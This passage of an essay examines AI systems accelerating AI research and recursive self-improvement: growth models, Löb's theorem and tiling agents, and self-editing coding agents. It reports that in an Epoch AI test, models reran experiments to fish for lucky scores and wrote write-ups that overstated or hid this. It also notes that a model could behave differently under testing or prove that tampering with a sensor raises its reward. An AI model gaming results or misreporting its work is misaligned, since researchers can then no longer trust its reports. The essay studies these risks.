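Much of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output.

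METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration bears on Hanson's bottleneck argument. METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. By the end of the study, employees using the best internal model guessed that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The two numbers cover different periods, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. But we would also expect a gap this wide if computing power, slow experiments or decisions about what to try still limited the pace.

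The Indian Express reports that AI contributed mostly as a research assistant, and that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

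### Rediscovering a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method on their own. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialized chips and asked them to beat a strong existing method for the later stages of training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

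GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the existing method, apparently by reusing older techniques. On a generous reading, its version achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain but trained much more slowly. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it had.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A self-improving system that mistook chance gains for real ones would install changes that did nothing, and a laboratory's researchers have to spend time catching such changes.

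Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra did best of all by partly reconstructing it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to reconstruct it and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that the models struggled both to come up with good ideas and to make them work.

The test covered only one invention, and the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are newer and unreleased. But its result agrees with a separate experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which agents without internet access tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled published ones.

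Anthropic responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that new paradigms are rare, and that most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal before it could produce original ideas. The pace would then depend on how much further known methods can be improved.

### Drexler's alternative to a self-modifying agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, anticipated much of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that AI development consists of tasks such as proposing designs, preparing data, training models and testing them. Developers can automate these one at a time, and better AI then helps with each task in the next round. The whole research process improves recursively without any system having to rewrite itself.

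In Drexler's account, the systems that make improvements are separate from the systems they improve. A program that designs better vision networks needs information about vision networks, but it doesn't need access to its own code or any goal beyond producing the requested design. He concluded that very advanced AI doesn't require a self-modifying agent, and that people could have the benefits of rapid progress without building one.

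So far, AI systems have helped build their successors in the way Drexler expected. When Sol trained Luna, neither model edited its own weights. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Drexler was less accurate in expecting specialized systems to do most of the work, since general models such as Claude now do many of the tasks he listed. But in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, which resembles his collection of services more than a single mind rewriting itself.

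Even if a self-improving agent is unnecessary, somebody might build one because it could be faster than the alternatives. An agent that could improve itself in minutes would have an advantage over a research system that had to wait for training runs. Drexler also expected automated research to accelerate, so his view changes what we should expect a takeoff to look like more than how long we should expect it to take.

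The likely order of events has also changed. Yudkowsky once expected people to design a readable mind, which would then do the research that made it superhuman. Learned systems are already doing some of that research, and if a readable, modular mind is easier to improve, they, rather than people, may design it.

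## Can a rewrite be checked before it is adopted?

People, a trained model or the system itself may write the next version of a self-improving system, but something still has to decide whether to install it. In ordinary software, a wrong decision usually leads to a crash and a patch. In a self-rewriting system, the faulty version goes on to write its successor, and the fault may be in the code that checks rewrites.

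### How faults build up

If each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, and the faults are independent, the chance that a chain of 100 rewrites introduces none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Chance that each rewrite is sound | 10 rewrites | 100 rewrites | 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

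A system that makes ten times as many rewrites needs a fault rate per rewrite about ten times lower to be equally safe. This is a problem for a takeoff that consists of thousands of small improvements.

The faults may not be independent either, because one of them could weaken the checker. Suppose a tenth of proposed rewrites are faulty, and the checker accepts every sound one and a tenth of the faulty ones. About 1.1 percent of the installed rewrites will then be faulty, and the chance that 20 in a row are all sound is 80 percent. If one fault causes the checker to accept half of the faulty proposals, the chance that the next 20 installed rewrites are all sound drops to 34 percent.

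Backups help only if somebody notices that something is wrong. A fault that appears only in rare conditions could survive for many versions. Lenat faced a mild case of this problem in EURISKO, whose rules could edit his safeguards, so he moved a small part of the program out of their reach. Fixing a checker in this way prevents rewrites from making it worse, but also from improving it.

### What a proof covers

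If the Gödel machine's axioms are true, its proofs keep a sequence of rewrites sound at any length, so faults don't build up. Requiring a proof also makes the machine miss some good rewrites.

But the axioms are hard to get right. One of Schmidhuber's sample hardware axioms describes a chip's instruction pointer, the number that identifies the next instruction to run. At each step the pointer goes up by one, unless it has reached its maximum or a certain bit signals a jump. Real chips don't always follow their specifications. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to a small number of divisions. A logically valid proof that assumed correct division could still have reached a false conclusion.

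Under another sample axiom, the machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If a robot could set those bits by tampering with a sensor, it might prove that tampering would increase its reward. The proof would be sound, but the axiom would not describe what the designers wanted.

Designers can lower the risk of a false axiom by assuming very little about the world, but the machine would then have difficulty proving that a given rewrite will help.

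### Löb's theorem

Even with true axioms, a machine has trouble proving that it should hand control to a successor that will make decisions by proof. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let *T* be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of logic that is strong enough for arithmetic. Write *T* ⊢ *P* for "*T* proves *P*", and □*P* for the statement, within *T*, that a proof of *P* exists. Löb's theorem is:

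if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

A system *T* can prove "if *T* can prove *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. This is surprising, because anyone who trusts *T* believes that sentence for every *P*. But when *P* is 0 = 1, the sentence amounts to saying that *T* never proves 0 = 1, which means that *T* is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

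The general proof is short. Suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

1. Using Gödel's method, we can write a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* has a proof, then *P*", or □*S* → *P*.
2. If *T* proves *S*, it also proves □*S* → *P*. It can verify its own proof of *S*, so it proves □*S* as well, and the two together give *P*.
3. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
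4. We supposed that *T* proves □*P* → *P*, so it also proves □*S* → *P*.
5. That is just what *S* says, so *T* proves *S*, and by step 2 it proves *P*.

### Why a machine can't endorse its own kind

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, applied this to a simple agent with a safe fallback action and a clever component, called the suggester, which they don't fully trust. The suggester can propose another action if it also supplies a proof in *T* that the action is at least as good as the fallback. A verifier checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the fallback action.

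We can easily see that this agent never does worse than its fallback, provided we believe what *T* proves. But suppose the agent is a robot whose fallback is to stand still, and it wants to install a new version of itself with a better suggester and the same *T*. It might try to reason as we did:

1. The new version will either stand still or take an action that it has proved, in *T*, to be at least as good as standing still.
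2. If it stands still, it does no worse than the fallback.
3. If it acts, the old version knows only that a proof exists. To conclude that the action really is good enough, it needs □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "this action is at least as good as standing still".
4. The old version doesn't know which action the new one will choose, so it needs □*P* → *P* for every action, including driving down the stairs.
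5. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only if it proves that driving down the stairs is at least as good as standing still, and likewise for everything else the robot could do.

A sensible *T* doesn't prove this, so the argument fails at step 4. The robot can't approve the new version this way, even though its designers can see that the change is safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The robot could avoid step 4 if it could predict exactly what the new version would do, but MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The robot therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, and Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way to do that.

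The theorem doesn't rule out a machine proving that a particular rewrite is useful. A program can prove that a new sorting routine sorts every list correctly in fewer steps, because that proof is only about the routine and doesn't rely on trusting later proofs. The proof becomes harder when the rewrite changes how, or how soon, the machine will approve future rewrites. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Proving that the faster code gives the same answers is ordinary work for a programmer, but to prove that finding proofs sooner will bring more reward, the machine may have to assume that what it later proves will be true.

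Fallenstein and Soares found another difficulty for the Gödel machine, which has to prove that switching programs now is strictly better than carrying on with its old one. If its axioms were inconsistent, the old program could later "prove" anything, and might by luck install the best possible program. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't use Fallenstein and Soares's general argument to show that switching now is better. It might still be able to prove a target theorem if it had so little time left to run that it could calculate both futures directly.

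### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest idea is to add an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, but this makes *T* inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. A good solution would have to let agents trust their successors without causing this paradox.

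Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that share its important properties, and those successors do the same, forming a repeating pattern. One of their proposals uses a tower of proof systems. The lowest, *T*₀, is ZFC, and each higher one adds an axiom that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*₀ and can't justify another this way. Designers could start at *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead, but each version would still have a weaker proof system than the last, even if it was much better at everything else.

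Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems in which each one can show that the next is trustworthy, so the rewrites never have to stop. However, this trust covers only statements that a computer could test at every moment and that a single failure would disprove. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a statement, but "Someone eventually presses the button" is not, because however long the button goes unpressed, someone could still press it later.

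Fallenstein and Soares adapted this to an agent that collects rewards over time and gives less weight to later ones. At any moment, the rewards still to come can add only a limited amount to the total. The agent can therefore turn a comparison between two infinite futures into a series of finite calculations. They were unable to extend the method to the Gödel machine, and they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

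Another approach has the agent reason with probabilities instead of proofs. An early attempt by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent that reasons with probabilities from trusting its successor, but he didn't prove that such an agent would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

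These results also need strong assumptions, such as that the agent always correctly predicts which action its future self will consider best. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax this assumption. In their analysis, an error in the agent's prediction carries over to the final result without growing, but the errors still have to shrink toward zero as the agent learns.

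Some people doubt that the obstacle matters. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent could hold its trust in its proofs as a belief outside the formal system, much as mathematicians trust ZFC without having proved it consistent. A reader asked how such a belief would affect the agent's actions if it never becomes an axiom. One answer is that the designers could write a rule that accepts any successor with the same verifier. The agent could then improve its suggester without proving that the verifier is sound. But people would have to judge whether the rule was safe, and the procrastination paradox shows how a reasonable-looking rule of trust can fail.

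### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addresses the practical problem of building a Gödel machine, which has to read and change its own program while that program is running. Early programmers often wrote self-modifying code to save expensive memory. The practice caused so many errors that it mostly died out, and modern languages hide a program's inner workings to make programs safer and faster.

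In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink argued that better tools for automated reasoning made self-modifying code worth trying again. People had made too many mistakes with it, but a machine might be able to work out when and how to change its own program. He was then still building the Gödel machine, with MIRI's help. Three years later, he and Schmidhuber joined Thórisson in proposing experience-based AI instead.

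### What AI theorem provers change

Finding proofs has since become much easier. AI systems now write long proofs in Lean, a language in which a fairly small program can check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts of new mathematics, all from a single model, that OpenAI released in October 2026. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution found. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses one of the results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that came with a Lean version. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

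The proofs can be very long. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Levent Alpöge found a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and that people compressed it to about 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Alpöge said the original code was "full of garbage", but Lean could still check it. A self-rewriting system could likewise use a proof that no person had understood.

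This resembles the agent that Fallenstein and Soares described, with the AI model as the suggester and Lean as the verifier. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap in it. A trained model can skip most of the blind search in Schmidhuber's original design, though this one still failed on most of the problems OpenAI gave it. Those were open problems in mathematics, which are far harder than proving that a sorting routine works.

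AI provers help less with the axioms. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen studied OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, and found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code did contain a correct solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. A mismatch like this could be more serious in a self-rewriting system, which might prove that one program was safe and then install another.

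Most mathematical problems have agreed definitions, but a target theorem has to describe the machine's hardware, its surroundings and what its designers value, and nobody knows how to write all that down accurately. For a large language model, there isn't even a formula for "better at science". Lean could still be useful for proving smaller claims, for example that a faster piece of training code gives exactly the same output as the old one.

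Formal proofs can also take time to write. By September 9, 2026, OpenAI's model had an ordinary written proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes some of the forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. *Secret Unified Physics Slop (2026)* reports that the formal version, written in Lean, was finished on October 16, 37 days later. Few rewrites would need a proof that hard, but a delay of this length in every round would rule out a takeoff within days.

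### Testing instead of proving

Yampolskiy considers searching for proofs infeasible in practice, and contrasts it with a system that is good enough at science to design and test its own replacement. Testing can detect benefits that nobody knows how to express in axioms. Test results are sometimes wrong, however, so the system needs a way to keep errors from accumulating.

Schmidhuber's learner of 1994 used a simple statistical rule. At each checkpoint, it calculated its average rate of reward since each change it had kept, and it required each rate to be higher than the rate since the previous change. If it had earned 10 points an hour over its whole life, 12 since its first change and 11 since its second, it would undo the second. The rule takes account of how early changes affect later ones, but the learner could still mistake a gain from easier surroundings for the effect of a change.

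A system can also test a new version before installing it. Suppose the old version completes 60 percent of a large collection of tasks, and the designers want at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a change that does nothing and an 80 percent chance of accepting one that helps. To detect a rise to 70 percent, they need to run each version on about 280 tasks. A rise to 62 percent takes about 7,400 tasks per version, and a rise to 61 percent about 30,000. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces these numbers, but confirming a gain half as large still takes about four times as many tasks. A system that is running out of large improvements would therefore spend more and more of its effort on testing.

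Repeated testing also lets some useless changes pass by chance. If a system tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, it will accept about five of them. Rerunning an experiment until it scores well, as the models in Epoch AI's test did, raises the chance that a useless change passes.

One solution is to set a limit on the total chance of error and spread it across all the tests. If the limit is 5 percent, the system could allow an error rate of 5 percent divided by *k*(*k* + 1) on test number *k*. That gives 2.5 percent on the first test, 0.83 percent on the second and about 0.0005 percent on the hundredth. These rates never add up to more than 5 percent, even if the tests go on forever. The hundredth test needs only about 4.5 times as many tasks as a test with a 5 percent error rate.

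This limits how often a lucky result is mistaken for an improvement, but only if the system counts every attempt and uses fresh tasks. It also can't rule out faults that the tasks don't reveal. As Yampolskiy notes, a general system may get better in one area and worse in another, so a higher average can hide a serious loss. Rare faults are especially hard to rule out. If a version runs 3,000 times without failing, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs under the same conditions. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. A version that recognized the tests and behaved differently during them could pass any number of them and still be faulty.

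| Check | What it guarantees | What happens over many rewrites | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a rewrite is useful | Higher expected utility, if the axioms are true | No errors build up while the axioms remain true | Anything the axioms describe wrongly |
| Proof that new code gives the same output | The same answer to every input, if the hardware works | The answers never change | Faults that the old code already had |
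| Statistical test with a limit on total error | A better average on similar tasks, with a small chance of error | The chance of ever accepting a useless change stays below the limit | Rare faults and new conditions |

Moser and colleagues' result implies that each of these checks must reject some good rewrites, accept some bad ones, or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

A system could combine proof and testing by proving that a rewrite leaves its testing code working exactly as before, then using that code to test everything else. Faults elsewhere in the system would then be less likely to weaken the testing code, but each round of improvement would still take as long as its tests.

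## Do the gains from self-rewriting compound?

Even a system that could check its rewrites perfectly might improve slowly. A fast takeoff requires each round of gains to make the next round quicker or larger. There is some evidence about whether this happens, because several research groups have built agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that do best on tests. However, all of these agents leave important parts of themselves unchanged.

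### A simple growth model

The simplest growth model makes two assumptions. One is that a system's ability equals all the research effort that has gone into it so far, raised to a power *r*:

ability = (total effort so far)^r

The other assumption is that a system twice as able does twice as much research per month. Whether the gains compound then depends on *r*, which measures how much ability each extra bit of research adds.

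If *r* is 2, ability doubles each time total effort grows by a factor of 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before. But the system works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, any number of further doublings would fit within about 41 months of the start. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort at twice the speed, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the one before, so it takes twice as long.

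| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

When *r* is 0.5, feedback still helps but doesn't prevent a slowdown, as with the tightly coupled designs in McNerney and colleagues' model.

Values of *r* close to 1 are hard to tell apart at first. When the fifth doubling begins, the system is already 16 times as capable as when it started. That doubling takes about 9 months if *r* is 1.1 and about 16 months if *r* is 0.9.

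### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the same problem as a question of returns on investment. He described three cases in terms of *k*, a quantity from his comparison with a nuclear reactor.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance, so an AI that spends *w* units of work on improving itself might gain only log(*w*). With base-2 logarithms, an AI that invests 1,000 units gains about 9.97. Reinvesting that gain raises the return to only 9.98, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which people could build a copy of the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve little more than one.

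In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI does a growing share of research, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

An "intelligence explosion" requires *k* to be well above 1 on gains that the AI can reinvest at once. This condition also comes from the comparison with the reactor. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile arrived late, from the breakdown of fragments of atoms that had already split. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the late neutrons set its slow pace. If the prompt neutrons, which are released as an atom splits, had brought *k* to 1.0006 on their own, the pile would have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

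For an AI, better code and rented computers bring fast gains, like prompt neutrons, while new chip factories bring slow ones, like delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky noted that an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year is far worse than one that returns 0.1 percent every hour, which compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. He accepted that improvements to code would eventually hit a ceiling. But he thought an AI could get far enough on code alone to solve problems such as predicting how proteins fold, and then use the solutions to build better hardware.

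As in his earlier keyhole argument, he expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough", with little chance of steady progress. The simple model partly supports this, because the pace stays constant forever only if *r* is exactly 1. But if *r* falls as the easy improvements run out, a system could speed up for a while and then slow down.

### Estimates of *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that once AI could do all AI research, software might improve at an accelerating rate even if the number of chips stayed the same. Davidson and Houlden then simulated this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, putting *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes both a stall and an explosion. In the simple model, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of the range and 0.61 times as long at the top.

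Their simulation is more detailed than the simple model. It includes a jump in research speed when AI first takes over the work, diminishing returns from running many AI researchers in parallel, and a limit on how good software can get. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in a single year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten.

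Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made in 2024 from past progress in software. Researchers made that progress while computers were getting faster every year, which let them run more experiments. If the extra experiments caused some of the progress, *r* will be lower when the number of chips stays fixed.

The need to run experiments could also weaken the other half of the loop, in which a more able system does more research. Suppose a system that becomes twice as able can do only 1.41 times as much research per month, because it has to wait for the same chips. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.26 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times, so progress would slow down rather than speed up. Estimates of *r* therefore aren't enough to predict the speed of a takeoff. We also need to know how much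 research AI systems can do with a fixed supply of computing power.

### The first self-editing agents

Today's self-editing agents let us observe the self-rewriting loop more directly. Each has a base model, a trained network such as GPT-5, and a scaffold, the code around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) says that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse, while changes to the model are slower but more stable. The best-known self-editing agents change only the scaffold.

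Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early self-rewriting program, in 2023. It began as a short program that asked a language model for several better versions of a piece of code, scored them and returned the best. The program then did the same to its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten program was better at improving code for new tasks, and it reinvented known search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, rewriting made the program worse.

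The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same skills to fix bugs in other people's software and to edit its own code. The best version so far makes the next edit. Its developers tested it on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass tests that it can't see. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) cite a rise from 17 to 53 percent in the share of problems the agent solved in a random sample from this set.

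### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help, and it keeps a large collection of its earlier versions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could open or overwrite only whole files.

The starting agent is the first entry in an archive. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive at random, with a chance proportional to this weight:

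weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first part favors agents with high scores, and the second favors agents the system hasn't tried often. Suppose one agent solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children, while another solves 40 percent and has none. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the weaker agent. An agent that solves 20 percent and has no children still has a weight of 0.05.

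Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent then adds this feature to its own code, which produces a child.

The child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the system tests the most promising agents on 200. Agents that have lost the ability to edit code can't modify themselves further, so the system discards them. All the others go into the archive, even if they did worse than their parents.

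After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing particular lines of a file and replacing short pieces of text. They had also learned to attempt a task several times and have another model choose the best attempt.

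The archive was useful because it kept two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that had scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues measured the value of each part of the system by running the system without it.

| Version of the system | Best SWE-bench score | Best score on 50 Polyglot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
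| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to compounding because the agents in that version improve at solving tasks, but the starting agent makes every edit. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the complete system, so better improvers seem to account for about a third of the gain. The complete system also broke its agents less often, with 51 percent of new agents still able to edit code, compared with 33 percent in the third-row version. This is good evidence that one improvement can help with the next, but it doesn't show that the process was speeding up.

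A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run of either of the last two versions in the table cost about $10,000. Better agents tended to cost more to run, which probably explains part of the difference. When an agent tries a task several times and picks the best answer, part of its higher score comes from the extra computing.

The improved scaffolds also worked with other models, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench scaffold solved 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting scaffold. But the best Polyglot scaffold raised that model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. The Polyglot scaffold had evolved with o3-mini solving the exercises, so many of its changes may have made up for weaknesses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have.

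### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's coding score as a measure of how well that agent can improve itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation (where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For the Self-Improving Coding Agent, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot.

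Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools every test result in the clade:

estimated potential = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants passed 40 of 120. Agent B passed 24 of 60, but its descendants passed 66 of 120. A has the better score, but A and its descendants together passed 39 percent of their tasks, while B and its descendants passed 50 percent, so the system would favor B. It chooses partly at random so that agents with few results still get a chance.

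This measure correlated at 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and at 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The pooled measure is also less noisy than a single agent's score because it draws on more test results. Some of the weakness of individual scores may therefore come from small samples rather than a real gap between coding and self-improvement.

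The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it avoids running many tests on an agent that keeps failing. After each test, it decides whether to run another or create a new agent. It creates agents less often as the search goes on, so it has about 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

Given 800 tests on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its starting agent's score from 40 to 56.7 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent with the same models and starting agent, which is two fewer tasks solved. The Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 50 percent before repeated errors stopped it. The difference in computing time is more impressive, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

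Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's potential could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's original machine. They assumed that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, finding proofs uses none of the budget, and every edit uses the same amount of it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates a clade's potential, so the original machine's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

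The weak correlations matter more for takeoff than the new record does. In the simple growth model, a more able system does research proportionally faster. But if an agent can get much better at fixing bugs without getting much better at redesigning itself, only part of each gain carries over to the next round of self-improvement.

### Letting the agent edit its improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure decides what the agent should change next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes improvements into one program, which can edit all of its own code. The program worked on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

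The improver made some useful changes to itself. It started recording scores to identify which changes had lasting benefits, and it kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it recorded that the latest change had made the system accept 94 percent of papers, and the next edit added stricter grounds for rejecting them.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the most direct test so far of whether a system had become better at making improvements. They gave old and new improvers an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and 50 rounds to build a better grader. The improvers themselves couldn't change during the test.

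| What the system kept from its earlier work | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the agent that solves tasks | 10 points |
| Only the improver | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The new improver was clearly better than the original, and what it had learned on other tasks carried over to this one. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting grader scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format would have immediately gained many points.

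Zhang and colleagues tested whether the advantage would last in a longer experiment, running the system for 200 rounds and letting the improver keep changing. The system reached 64 percent accuracy when it started from the experienced improver and 61 percent when it started from scratch, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If gains compounded strongly, a head start should grow, but here it had nearly disappeared. One possible reason is that both versions were approaching the highest score the base model could manage. A grader that people had designed for the task scored 67 percent.

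Making the improver editable didn't clearly help with coding either. The system's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Better evidence for each edit

The highest scores come from an agent that learns more from its failures. Earlier systems usually planned an edit after looking at one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two other kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks to find a shared weakness. In the other, it compares its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task.

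Suppose an agent fails a task because it edits the wrong file. From that failure alone, it might conclude that the task's unusual folder names were the cause. If it made the same mistake on a second task, it probably has a general problem with finding files. If another agent solved the task by searching for the error message first, the first agent could adopt that habit. These comparisons need no extra tests, because the archive already holds the records.

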